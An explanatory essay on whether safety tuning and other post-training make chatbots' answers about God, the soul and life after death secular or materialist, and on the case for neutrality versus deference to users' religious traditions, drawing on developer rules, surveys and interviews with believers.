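# How safety tuning affects the religious and metaphysical stances of AI systems

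## What it means for a language model to take a religious stance

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. Some of them ask about God, the soul and the dead, and the chatbot has to give some reply. Some researchers argue that the training that makes these systems safe to release also makes their replies to such questions more secular or materialist.

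"Is there life after death?" is a typical question of this kind. A chatbot might give any of these replies, all three invented:

- "No. Consciousness depends on the brain and ends when the brain stops working."
- "Yes. Death is a passage, and the person you loved goes on."
- "Christians and Muslims expect a resurrection, Hindus and many Buddhists expect rebirth, and many other people think death is the end. Nobody has settled the matter."

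A chatbot that gives the denial or the affirmation plainly takes a side. The survey of views seems neutral, but a convinced Muslim and a convinced atheist would both reject the claim in its last sentence. The chatbot's stance also depends heavily on what it does in other conversations. If it gives the survey to anyone who asks, but treats death as the end whenever it helps someone write a eulogy, the survey is a poor guide to its stance.

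A stance is a stable tendency to answer as if a contested claim were true, false or irrelevant. This definition does not assume that the model has or lacks inner conviction.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed text to a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step the network estimates the probability of every possible next token, given the ones before it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). An algorithm then adjusts the connections to improve the estimate, and the process runs for weeks or months over up to trillions of words. The result is a base model, which Millière and Buckner call a "highly capable but hardly useful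 completion engine".

A base model's response to the question of whether there is life after death depends on the surrounding text. If the question appears at the top of what looks like a parish newsletter, the model is likely to continue with a yes. Under the heading of a sceptics' forum, a no is more likely, and in a list of essay topics the model may just add more questions. Researchers can still get something like an answer by formatting the text as a conversation in which a user asks the question, then letting the model write the assistant's reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers traditionally made rudimentary assistants this way.

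Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen material, such as sample questions with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of reply that people prefer and penalise the others. In a third technique, they reward correct answers to problems that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The result is the tuned model, which is the version the public uses.

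Safety tuning is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful or misleading output. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse requests for help taking over someone's computer. They also use it to stop a model from claiming to be conscious, because such claims can feed delusions in some users, according to Kim, Street and colleagues (2026). In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, they tested whether this training also affects answers about God and the afterlife.

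"Post-training did it" and "safety tuning did it" are therefore different claims, and the first is much easier to support. Imagine a base model that leans toward yes on life after death and a tuned version of it that leans toward no. Something in post-training made the difference, but there are many candidates:

- The people who wrote the sample replies may have had secular habits of speech.
- The people who compared replies may have liked a dry, academic tone.
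- Rewards for accuracy may have taught the model to assert only what a reference work would back.
- Long practice at mathematics and code may have carried a technical manner over into everything else.
- Training to deny its own consciousness may have spread to the model's treatment of souls in general.

Only the last of these is clearly safety tuning, and comparing the model before and after all of them shows only their combined effect. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of post-training caused a change, because their before-and-after comparison uses a single pair of models. They suggest that researchers could question a model whose developers release a copy after every stage of training, or separate the training data that rewards helpfulness from the data that rewards harmlessness and test the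 effect of each.

The line between safety tuning and other tuning is a little blurred. A reviewer who marks down the reply "your grandmother is watching over you" as unsupported is both controlling quality and protecting users from misleading output. The distinction still matters in practice. If safety tuning causes a secular tilt, developers may have to give up some safety to make a model more even-handed about religion. But if the tilt comes from the tastes of a few hundred reviewers, a more varied group might remove it without making the model less safe.

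Two other influences on a model's religious stance come from outside post-training. Before pre-training, developers filter the text to remove duplicates and harmful material, which could also reduce the amount of some kinds of religious writing. After training, companies that build the model into a product often add standing instructions (a "system prompt") and software that blocks certain inputs or outputs. These additions may affect the answers users see, so researchers who want to study the tuned model have to question it without them.

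### In what sense a model believes anything

Researchers in this field mostly use "belief" in a functional sense, which avoids the objection that programs believe nothing. For Lopez-Sola and colleagues, a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Suppose we suspect that a chatbot treats death as final. We would then predict that, when asked "Will I see my mother again?", it will offer memories and photographs, and that, when asked to plan a memorial, it will plan for the comfort of the living and leave out prayers for the dead. If these predictions hold across many wordings and many days, the chatbot has that stance, regardless of what happens inside it.

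In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we can understand the models we talk to as having "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. Interpretivism, an older and controversial theory, holds that this is all there is to believing. Chalmers's definition doesn't depend on that theory, so one can say that a chatbot quasi-believes in an afterlife and leave open whether it believes in one. The definition is easy to meet. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers grants that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map also has quasi-beliefs.

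Philosophers disagree about whether to ascribe beliefs to language models. In the range of views Millière and Buckner describe, some philosophers think doing so is simply a mistake, some treat it as a useful fiction, and some hold that anything that really answers questions must have the beliefs that answering requires. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds loose talk of a chatbot's beliefs natural but urges care, because a simple chatbot does not share our world and cannot, for example, look to see whether a pot is full of water. He thinks less care is needed as models gain images, web access and other ways to find things out. People have no agreed way to check whether there is life after death, so on that question the limitation is less specific to machines.

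Congdon's objection is harder to answer. He points out that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse as soon as it is told to play a villain, and he doubts that a state so easily reversed counts as even a quasi-belief. Part of the answer depends on whose belief it is. Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author who can write many characters. On their account, post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and it makes more sense to ascribe beliefs to the Assistant than to the underlying model. When a user asks for an Easter sermon in the voice of a Pentecostal preacher, the beliefs expressed in the sermon belong to the preacher. A religious stance depends on what the Assistant does when nobody has asked it to play a part.

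That reply does not cover cases where an answer flips because the researcher changed a word or reordered the options. In those cases there may be no stance to find. Millière and Buckner report that some philosophers doubt for this reason that models have stable belief-like states at all. Careful researchers guard against the problem by asking repeatedly. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked each model every question ten times in separate conversations. They shuffled the options on every call in one questionnaire and wrote paraphrases of every item for another.

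Researchers can also look for beliefs inside the network. Millière and Buckner relay four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like: it should track the truth, cohere with the model's other states, be detectable by the same method across subject areas, and guide what the model writes. The truth condition can't be applied to life after death because nobody can verify the answer, but the conditions about coherence and guiding output still apply. A model that denies an afterlife and then explains what the dead are now doing fails the coherence condition, so it does not have a view on the matter.

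### Where a stance can show

The most obvious place to look for a model's religious stance is in what it asserts when asked. A researcher can ask it "Is there life after death?", offer a scale or a set of options, and compare its choices with those of people who took the same survey. This is quick and produces numerical results, but it can force the model to choose a position, since surveys often have no option for "it depends whom you ask".

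A model's stance can also show in what it leaves out when the user hasn't mentioned religion. For example, a widower writes that he hasn't been able to sleep since the funeral and asks what might help. The chatbot suggests regular hours, a daily walk, a bereavement group and a visit to the doctor. This is good advice and doesn't deny any religious claim, but many people would put a priest, an imam or a prayer high on the list. A chatbot that never mentions these across a thousand such conversations is treating religion as irrelevant. Survey questions would not catch this omission. To measure it, someone has to decide which conversations called for mentioning religion, and people will disagree about that.

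Finally, a model can take a religious stance by treating rival faiths unevenly. It might write that Christians "believe" in resurrection and that Hindus have a "myth" of rebirth. It might agree to write a joke about one religion's paradise but refuse the same joke about another's. A single reply is weak evidence of uneven treatment, so researchers need enough matched pairs of requests, differing only in the religion named, to tell a pattern from chance.

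These tendencies need not occur together, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model could decline to take sides whenever someone asks about the afterlife, leave religion out of every conversation about grief, and treat all faiths with the same courtesy.

### Secular answers, materialist answers and settled facts

The chatbot's advice to the widower was secular, in that it used no religious ideas, but it was not materialist, because it neither asserted nor assumed that only physical things exist. A bishop could have given the same advice. If the chatbot had added that the man's wife now exists only in his memory, the advice would have been materialist. Critics who count every secular answer as a denial of religion will greatly overestimate how often chatbots deny it.

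Atheism and materialism also differ, since a person can reject God and still expect rebirth. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ask about them separately in their questionnaire. One question is about a divine being and offers deism, theism, agnosticism and atheism as options. Another is about the nature of the universe and offers only two options, that a spiritual dimension is real or that nothing exists but ordinary matter and energy. Unlike the first question, this one has no option for "unknown", so a model reported as choosing materialism might have chosen "unknown" if it had been available.

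Their questionnaire also asks separately which sources of knowledge are reliable, and respondents can pick several, including science, revelation and tradition. This reflects a distinction between methodological naturalism, the method of looking for natural causes, and metaphysical naturalism, the doctrine that there are only natural causes. A doctor who studies near-death experiences by measuring oxygen and brain activity is following the method, and may also be religious. Someone who concludes from this that such experiences are nothing but brain activity has also adopted the doctrine.

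A chatbot can move from reporting scientific findings to making a metaphysical claim in a single sentence. Taken literally, "There is no scientific evidence for life after death" describes only what science has found. A reader who thinks science is the only source of evidence will read it as a denial of life after death, while a reader who trusts scripture will read it as a statement about scientific research. Whether such a sentence counts as materialist depends on how the model uses it in the rest of its answer.

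A last distinction is between contested metaphysical questions and empirical questions that some believers dispute. The age of the Earth is an empirical question. Several independent dating methods put it in the billions of years, so a chatbot that reports this figure to a user who believes the Earth is young is not taking a religious stance in the sense used here, though the user may well feel that it is. Whether there is life after death is a contested metaphysical question, since informed people disagree about it and no agreed test can settle it. Some questions mix the two kinds. A trial can show whether patients recover faster when strangers pray for them, but not whether God heard the prayers. A fair assessment of a chatbot's reply to such a question has to separate the empirical part from the metaphysical part first.

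### What developers might aim for

Critics and defenders of current chatbots often want different things from them. Neutrality means favouring no side. A neutral chatbot asked about life after death sets out the main views and leaves the choice to the user, much as companies tend to ask in their rules for contested topics. Deference means answering from the user's own tradition, or in proportion to what people believe, so a Muslim who asks is told what Islam teaches about the grave and the resurrection. Honest uncertainty means that the model says how likely it takes an afterlife to be, on what grounds, and how unsure it is, even if the answer pleases neither believers nor atheists.

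## The case for neutrality

Defenders of neutrality usually begin with the size of a chatbot's audience. A priest who tells a widow that she will see her husband again influences one household, and her atheist neighbour may tell her the opposite the next day. A popular chatbot answers the same question for millions of people, and any slant in its answer is repeated across those conversations. Because a few companies train the models that roughly a billion people use, defenders argue that these companies should not tilt their models' answers about God, the soul or the dead, even if all their employees are sure of the truth.

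### The argument in steps

1. A few developers shape the answers that a very large number of people receive, and most of those people cannot tell how.
2. On contested metaphysical questions, informed people disagree and no agreed test decides between them.
3. Anyone with that much influence over other people's beliefs should favour one side only for reasons that people on the other sides could accept.
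4. Where there is no agreed test, developers have no such reasons.
5. So developers should train their models not to favour a side on these questions.

A Catholic who is certain of the resurrection and an atheist who is certain that death is the end can both accept every premise of the argument for neutrality, because none of them requires that there is no truth about the afterlife or that nobody knows it. This makes the argument attractive to companies whose customers include both.

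The third premise needs the most support, which its defenders can provide by reversing the roles. If devout believers in rebirth owned the most popular chatbot and trained it to tell every mourner that the dead return, atheists, Christians and Muslims would all object. Few would withdraw the objection on learning that the owners were sincere. They would be objecting to a use of power, so the same objection applies to a company of sincere materialists. OpenAI expresses a related worry in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it says it wants more people to be able to help shape AI, rather than a few controlling it.

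A critic can answer that publishers and newspapers take religious positions all the time without wronging anyone. But readers of a Catholic newspaper know its religious stance, whereas a general-purpose chatbot isn't labeled with one. Readers can also switch newspapers, while switching chatbots helps only if the main ones lean in different directions, which is an empirical question.

### Public reason and three kinds of neutrality

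The third premise adapts an idea from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that when citizens and officials decide fundamental political questions, they should rely on reasons that others could reasonably accept, whatever they believe about God or the good life. He called this public reason. Under this standard, for example, a judge who believes in hell should not use that belief to justify a ruling.

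Rawls exempted what he called the background culture of churches, universities and clubs from his requirement that arguments rest on shared reasons. People there may argue from everything they believe. A private conversation with a chatbot about death is much closer to this background culture than to a courtroom. If developers required every answer to use only terms that all users share, they would strip religious reasoning out of private conversations, which Rawls never proposed. His requirement fits better as a demand on the developers' rules. OpenAI should be able to defend the way its models handle religion with reasons that a Hindu, a Muslim and an atheist could each accept.

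Philosophers also distinguish several meanings of "neutral". Richard Arneson, a critic of neutrality as an ideal, separates three in *Liberal Neutrality on the Good* (2003). He writes about states, but the distinctions also apply to developers.

Neutrality of aim means not trying to promote one side. For example, a developer meets this standard on the question of an afterlife if it does not try to make users more or less likely to believe in one.

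Neutrality of justification means that the reasons for a policy do not assume that one side is right or better. A policy can have it without neutrality of aim. For example, a company that trained its model to affirm the majority religion in each country, purely to sell more subscriptions, would be promoting a side, but its reason would not depend on whether that religion is true. The reverse is easier to overlook. A developer that told its model to list the views on life after death "because nobody can know" would not be promoting any side, but its reason is a sceptical doctrine that most religions reject. A better justification would be its own position as a developer and the lack of an agreed test for these views.

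Neutrality of effect means that no side gains or loses followers because of an AI system's answers. No developer can achieve this. The same courteous account of six rival views may leave a teenager in a devout village less sure of her own and make a teenager in a secular suburb curious about religion. Rawls thought it futile for even a just state to try to cancel such effects. The baseline for measuring them is also unclear, since the teenager might otherwise have asked an uncle, a search engine or nobody.

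A developer can adopt a neutral aim by deciding to, and can show that its justification is neutral by publishing its reasons. Neither guarantees even-handed answers, because post-training can bias a model without anyone intending it. A developer that takes neutrality seriously therefore also has to check what the model writes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the newest version of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also not tell people what they seem to want to hear. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), adds that the model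 should not adopt a viewpoint by guessing at the user's preferences. So if two users named Fatima and Dave both ask whether there is life after death, they should get the same default answer.

The case is less clear if Fatima has mentioned her mosque in earlier conversations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also wants the model to use past conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. A remark about a mosque is evidence of a preference but not a request for an Islamic answer. Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases like this.

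Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and the older wording shows how the rules would apply to religion. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model never to push users toward an agenda of its own, including by emphasizing points selectively, leaving out certain viewpoints or refusing to discuss a controversial topic. By default, the model was to present the strongest arguments for each position. Users and developers could change this, so a company building a Bible-study app could have the model answer from a Christian point of view.

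That version sorted questions into types. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model was to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it was generally to set out the context and varying perspectives without taking a stance. "Is there life after death?" fits neither type well, because it asks about a fact but people disagree about it much as they disagree about euthanasia. Much of the model's stance would therefore depend on how it classified the question. If it treated the question as factual, it would look for scientific support and probably lean toward no, whereas if it treated the question as moral, it would survey the different views.

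Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides of deep disagreements. Under the constitution, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If asked for its opinion, it may politely decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. It should also be able to make the best case for a position it does not hold, in words that people who do hold it would recognise as their own. This standard is demanding for religion, because a case for the resurrection that satisfies a practising Christian has to do more than list psychological reasons why people find the idea comforting.

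Neither company gives religion much space. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, found "almost no mentions of religion" in the 2025 Spec and the constitution. OpenAI mentioned it once, in its rules on objectivity, which asked the model to present less mainstream cultural, religious or political traditions with proper context and respect. Most of the examples around that rule concern public affairs, such as taxes on the wealthy and affirmative action.

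Rules made for politics do not fit religion well. A dispute over a tax usually has two recognisable sides, and a model can give each a paragraph, but a question about the dead has a dozen or more answers, some of which overlap. Religious people also often want to know what to do, such as which prayers to say and for how long, and a summary of arguments does not help with that.

### The neutral answer and two hard cases

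A reply that follows these rules might read:

"People disagree about what happens after death, and there is no test that all sides accept. Christians and Muslims generally expect a resurrection and a judgement. Hindus and most Buddhists expect rebirth, though Buddhists usually deny that a permanent soul passes from one life to the next. Many other people think a person ends at death, mainly because memory and awareness depend so closely on the brain. Those who disagree reply that this dependence shows how the mind works during life but leaves open what happens afterwards. I can explain any of these views in more detail, or make the best case for one."

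The reply uses the wording "there is no test that all sides accept" instead of "nobody has settled the matter". Convinced believers and atheists would both reject the second wording because they think the matter is settled, but both can agree that the other side does not accept their proof. The reply also gives reasons for both sides. A weaker version would describe religions as having beliefs and science as having evidence.

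Suppose a user writes that her brother died on Tuesday and asks whether she will see him again. Neutrality limits which side the model favours, but it does not require the model to reply with a survey of beliefs. Such a reply would be cruel, and people who object to neutrality often have something like it in mind. The model could instead say that it is sorry, ask what her brother was like, and ask whether she or her family have a faith they are leaning on. If she says they are Catholic, it can tell her what Catholics hope for and which prayers they say for the dead, presenting these as Catholic teachings.

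A neutral AI system should be as wary of telling a mourner "he lives on in your memories" as of saying "he is in a better place". To many believers, the first suggests that he lives on nowhere else, even though it sounds safe.

This still leaves her without the yes she may have wanted, which a kind friend might just give her. In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it would be replacing the person's judgement with its own. A chatbot does something close to that when it decides a mourner needs to hear yes and says it without knowing that it is true. Most defenders of neutrality would accept withholding the yes in her case, since a model trained to say it to her would say it to every mourner who wrote in.

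The other hard case is a user who writes, "Yes or no. Is there life after death? I don't want a list." Under Anthropic's rules, Claude may decline to give an opinion. OpenAI has given its models more freedom. In the 2025 Spec, a user says he will be punished unless the model picks a side in a debate, and OpenAI approves a reply in which the model flips an imaginary coin that lands on yes. In the new version, the model can take a side when asked.

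For defenders of neutrality, the most consistent choice is for the model to decline to take a side. A model that surveys the different views and then says "no" to everyone who presses it has a materialist stance that shows only under pressure. At the scale of a popular chatbot, that is the tilt that neutrality is meant to prevent. Answering at random would favour neither side over many conversations, but it would not give users the judgement they asked for. A chatbot that declines can explain that it talks with people of every faith and none, that it does not pick a side on this question, and that it will argue either side as hard as the user likes. Some users will find this evasive, but it is at least honest about what the model is doing, provided that the model does not also claim to have no leaning when tests show that it has one.

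### Whether any answer can be neutral

Wingate and colleagues warn that "Secularism is not necessarily neutrality". The neutral answer above illustrates their concern because it describes resurrection from outside, as something that a group of people expect. To a believer, this may sound like a secular observer cataloguing religions. Jürgen Habermas similarly objected that, under Rawls's view, religious citizens have to translate their reasons into another vocabulary before using them in politics, while secular citizens mostly do not.

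Defenders of neutrality can accept much of this. Rawls excluded arguments from a complete non-religious philosophy for the same reason he excluded arguments from scripture: neither is common ground. A developer can apply the same rule to a model's vocabulary. If the model says that Christians "believe" in resurrection, it should also say that materialists "believe" death is the end. But setting faiths side by side treats them as alternatives, which some believers reject, and no choice of words will fix that. The model could avoid the comparison only by speaking from within one faith, which would be harder to justify to everyone else.

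Someone also has to choose which views a survey includes. The answer above leaves out Jews, Sikhs, Jains, spiritualists and the many people who honour ancestors they believe are present. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told the model to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict. Wingate and colleagues cite an estimate that 75 to 80% of the world's people identify with a religion, so a model that goes by acceptance would give religious views most of the space. Evidential support gives no clear result, because the sides disagree about whether scripture and religious experience are evidence.

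A developer can reply that it will publish its rule for choosing which views to include, so that anyone left out can see why and argue about it. That is a fair reply, but neutrality itself doesn't provide a way to decide how much space a view deserves, so the rule has to be based on something else. Counting believers is a form of deference, and weighing evidence is most of what honest uncertainty requires.

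Buyl and colleagues (2026) raise a more general doubt about neutrality in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe thousands of political figures and found that how favourable the descriptions were differed systematically by the models' region of origin. According to Wingate and colleagues, Buyl's team concluded that "maximal neutrality" may be "fundamentally impossible to achieve". The study concerned political figures, so it is only indirect evidence about religion, but the reasoning extends easily because training always involves choices made by people with backgrounds of their own.

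Even if no model is perfectly neutral, some can be closer to neutral than others, and developers need a way to measure the difference. Anthropic has built one for politics. In *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), it sent models 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. An AI grader then checked whether the two replies were equally thorough and willing to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94% of the pairs and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%.

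A developer could do the same for religion by asking for the best case that the dead will rise and the best case that they won't, then comparing the two. The test would catch a model that argues one side well and the other weakly, but it would not show whether the developer had chosen the right sides to compare. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a more general set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec. The company admits that its models do not yet follow it fully.

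### When the evidence is lopsided

Balance would mislead users on empirical questions that some believers dispute, such as the age of the Earth, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants that. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. Anthropic limits Claude's reticence mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous.

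Wingate and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 how old the universe is, and it answered about 13.8 billion years, with the measurements behind the figure. They cite the reply as a missed opportunity because it mentions neither creation narratives nor the long exchange between cosmology and religion. Many of the Americans they surveyed also expected some religious content in an answer to that question. A defender of neutrality can reply that the user asked for a number that measurement can supply, and that leaving out Genesis does not deny that God made the universe. The same omission would be much harder to defend if the user had asked why there is a universe at all.

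Some materialists would say that the existence of an afterlife, like the age of the universe, is a question that evidence has largely settled. Brain damage can remove memories, skills and even a person's character, so they conclude that nothing is left to survive when the whole brain dies. On their view, the survey makes an afterlife seem more plausible than it is, because the evidence has almost ruled it out. Some religious philosophers think that argument or revelation establishes that there is an afterlife.

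A developer can justify neutrality without judging between the arguments, simply by observing that informed people are divided and have no agreed test for settling the question. Academic philosophers, who know these arguments well, are divided on a closely related question. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about half favoured physicalism about the mind, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and about a third rejected it.

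This standard depends on who counts as informed, and a developer that counted only neuroscientists or only theologians would get a different result. The most a developer can offer is therefore approximate neutrality. It can decline to take a side by default, describe every view in terms that its holders accept, argue each side equally well on request, and publish its reasons for treating a question as open. These practices rule out a chatbot that tells all its users that death is the end, or that it is not. They give much less guidance on how to answer a widower who asks how to sleep after his wife's funeral, because a survey of the world's religions would be out of place in advice about insomnia.

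## The case for deference to users and their traditions

Supporters of deference argue that a technology company has no better standing than the user's own community to answer a contested metaphysical question, so the model should answer from what that community believes. A widower, for example, may already belong to a tradition with a good deal to say about grief. If he is a practising Catholic, his friends have probably offered to have a Mass said for his wife, and supporters want a chatbot to start from facts like these.

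Deference to users and their traditions can mean three different proposals. A chatbot could answer within a faith that the user has disclosed. It could match the distribution of beliefs in some population, so that its answers are about as religious as the people it serves. Or it could explain a little and then send the user to a tradition's own authorities, such as an imam or a rabbi. People who favour one of these proposals often dislike the others. For example, Egypt's Grand Mufti wants Muslims to take serious personal questions to a scholar, however good a chatbot's Islamic answers are.

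### Three kinds of pluralism

Computer scientists have worked on similar ideas under the name "pluralistic alignment", which means building AI systems that serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. If asked whether there is life after death, such a model would describe resurrection, rebirth and extinction in one reply, much as a neutral model would.

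A steerably pluralistic model answers a question in a way that faithfully reflects a given attribute, such as a value or a school of thought. If the attribute is "Theravada Buddhist", the model should explain rebirth as happening without a permanent soul. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the answer must be faithful to the perspective, and that a change in the answer is little evidence of this. For example, a model that only adds "inshallah" to its usual paragraph about grief has changed its answer in response to the user's religion but hasn't represented that religion.

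A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen group of people would. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* writes this as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x for group g, and P_H is the share of people in that group who give it. If 70% of a country's adults believe in an afterlife, a model asked whether there is one should answer yes in about 70 of 100 separate conversations.

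Steerable pluralism corresponds to answering within the faith a user has disclosed, and distributional pluralism corresponds to matching the views of a population. The scheme does not cover referring people to an imam, because all three of its definitions concern the content of the model's own answers.

### Answering within the user's faith

A woman who says she is Muslim and asks what happens in the grave probably wants to know what Islam teaches. Answering her in those terms is useful and need not be dishonest. Under Anthropic's constitution, explaining what a religious teaching means to believers does not count as endorsing it, provided the context makes the framework clear.

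In *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) give a sense of why believers want this deference. They interviewed 15 practising Hindus in Bangladesh, including a 52-year-old woman who had never studied scripture closely. She describes an office problem or a family quarrel to a chatbot and asks whether any verse applies. She calls the tool "kind of like a bridge" to teachings she values but does not know well.

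For a Sunni Muslim, the answer about life after death could be quite direct:

"Yes, Islam teaches that there is. The dead wait in a state called barzakh, where angels question them in the grave. On the Last Day God raises everyone, judges them and sends them to paradise or hell."

Islamic jurists distinguish matters of consensus (ijma') from matters of legitimate disagreement (ikhtilaf). In *Islamic Reflections on Anthropic's Constitution*, Kadous (2026) suggests that Claude borrow this distinction by analogy to decide how plainly to speak. When explaining Sunni teaching on the dead, the model could then state the doctrine of resurrection without hedging and report differences where scholars disagree.

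A Hindu user needs a different sort of answer. Das and colleagues point out that karma, rebirth and liberation (moksha) recur across Hindu traditions but vary in meaning and importance. The model might write:

"Most Hindu traditions teach that you are reborn into lives shaped by your past actions until you reach liberation. They differ on what liberation is. In Advaita, you realise that your deepest self was never separate from ultimate reality, while in Dvaita, the soul stays distinct from God for ever. Do you follow a particular school or teacher?"

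Current models may not manage this. One man in the study found that their replies favored devotional stories about particular deities and neglected the more abstract non-dual philosophy. A woman asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, and got an answer about the god Rama. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common such errors are, but they show that any answer presented as "the Hindu answer" favors some forms of Hinduism over others.

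If a user hasn't disclosed their beliefs, the model has no tradition to defer to. It can respond with a question about those beliefs or with a neutral survey of views, so a proposal for deference always has to be paired with another that covers these cases.

Religious people also seem unusually united on one limit, that a model should not pose as a sacred figure. Several of the Hindus whom Das and colleagues interviewed were disturbed by videos and chatbots in which Krishna appears to speak, and one said this "borders on blasphemy". In the critique *Claude's Constitution*, Navon (2026), a rabbi who works on the ethics of AI, asks Anthropic to forbid Claude from letting users think they are talking to God, Jesus, angels or dead people. A model can tell the bereaved what their faith teaches about the dead without speaking in a dead person's voice.

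### Matching what a population believes

Supporters of matching first ask whose views a model reflects now. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that training on average human preferences smooths over legitimate differences between groups, though people often call it "democratic". Kadous reports Pourdavood's finding that Claude's values resemble those of northern European and English-speaking countries and often fall outside the range of every population surveyed. A developer that matched its model to a named population could at least say whose views the model reflects, and anyone could check.

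Tuned models can differ greatly from the public on life after death. Kim and colleagues asked three small open models whether they believed in it and compared the answers with those of Americans in the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll. On a scale from −1 for no to +1 for yes, the tuned models averaged −0.73 and the Americans +0.61. If every answer is treated as a plain yes or no, about 14% of the models' answers and 80% of the Americans' were yes. The models date from 2024, so the gap may be a different size for current ones.

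A model matched to Americans would therefore tell a user who had disclosed nothing "yes" in about 80 conversations out of 100 and "no" in the rest. A Sunni Muslim would be told "yes" almost every time if the reference group is Sunni Muslims, and less often if it is the population of Sweden. In a survey of nearly 30,000 Indian adults that the Pew Research Center published in 2021, only about 40% of Hindus said they believed in reincarnation. A model matched to them would affirm rebirth less than half the time, although most textbook accounts of Hinduism treat it as central.

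This approach is flawed as a way to answer individuals, because two sisters who ask the same question may get opposite answers. Sorensen and colleagues do not recommend it for that purpose. They see it as mainly useful for simulating populations, for example when researchers test a survey before giving it to people. They leave open who the target population of a general chatbot like ChatGPT would be.

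Even in a well-chosen population, people's views show only how many hold each belief. The fact that 80% of Americans expect an afterlife does not make an afterlife 80% likely or give the other 20% a reason to change their minds. Matching a model to a population's views serves minorities worst. Bangladesh is mostly Muslim but has about 13 million Hindus, and a model matched to the whole country would nearly always give them a Muslim answer.

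Supporters can reply that the model should report how many people hold a view without using that number to choose its own answer. "About four in five Americans say there is life after death" is true whether or not there is one. For cases where a majority holds harmful views, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers first limit the model to reasonable answers. Both changes are sensible, but a model that only reports the figures is giving a neutral survey with percentages and no longer matches its answers to anyone's views.

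### Sending users to their own authorities

Nazir 'Ayyad, the Grand Mufti of Egypt, makes the fullest case for referral. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's ruling on a religious question, and 'Ayyad argues in *Resolving Family Issues* that, beyond finding the right texts, the scholar has to know the sources and the law, understand the questioner's circumstances and apply general principles to them. A question about divorce may follow years of hurt or money trouble, and the couple may need mediation. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that his divorce has taken effect, he may act on it that night, and the chatbot, unlike a mufti, does not answer before God for the mistake.

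This argument would hold however much the technology improved, because a model that passed every test of Islamic law would still lack authority and accountability. 'Ayyad does think Muslims can use AI to find and translate texts, summarise scholarly positions and help them frame a question before they see a scholar.

His institution, Dar al-Ifta, has publicly taken the same position. In January 2026 it ruled that Muslims may not rely independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, according to Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). Delegates from more than 80 countries attended a conference it hosted in August 2025. They called for campaigns to warn the public about unreviewed religious answers from AI applications, according to Dar al-Ifta's *Egypt's Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference*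 (2025). They also called for new AI tools to serve fatwa bodies, so supervision seems to be the main issue.

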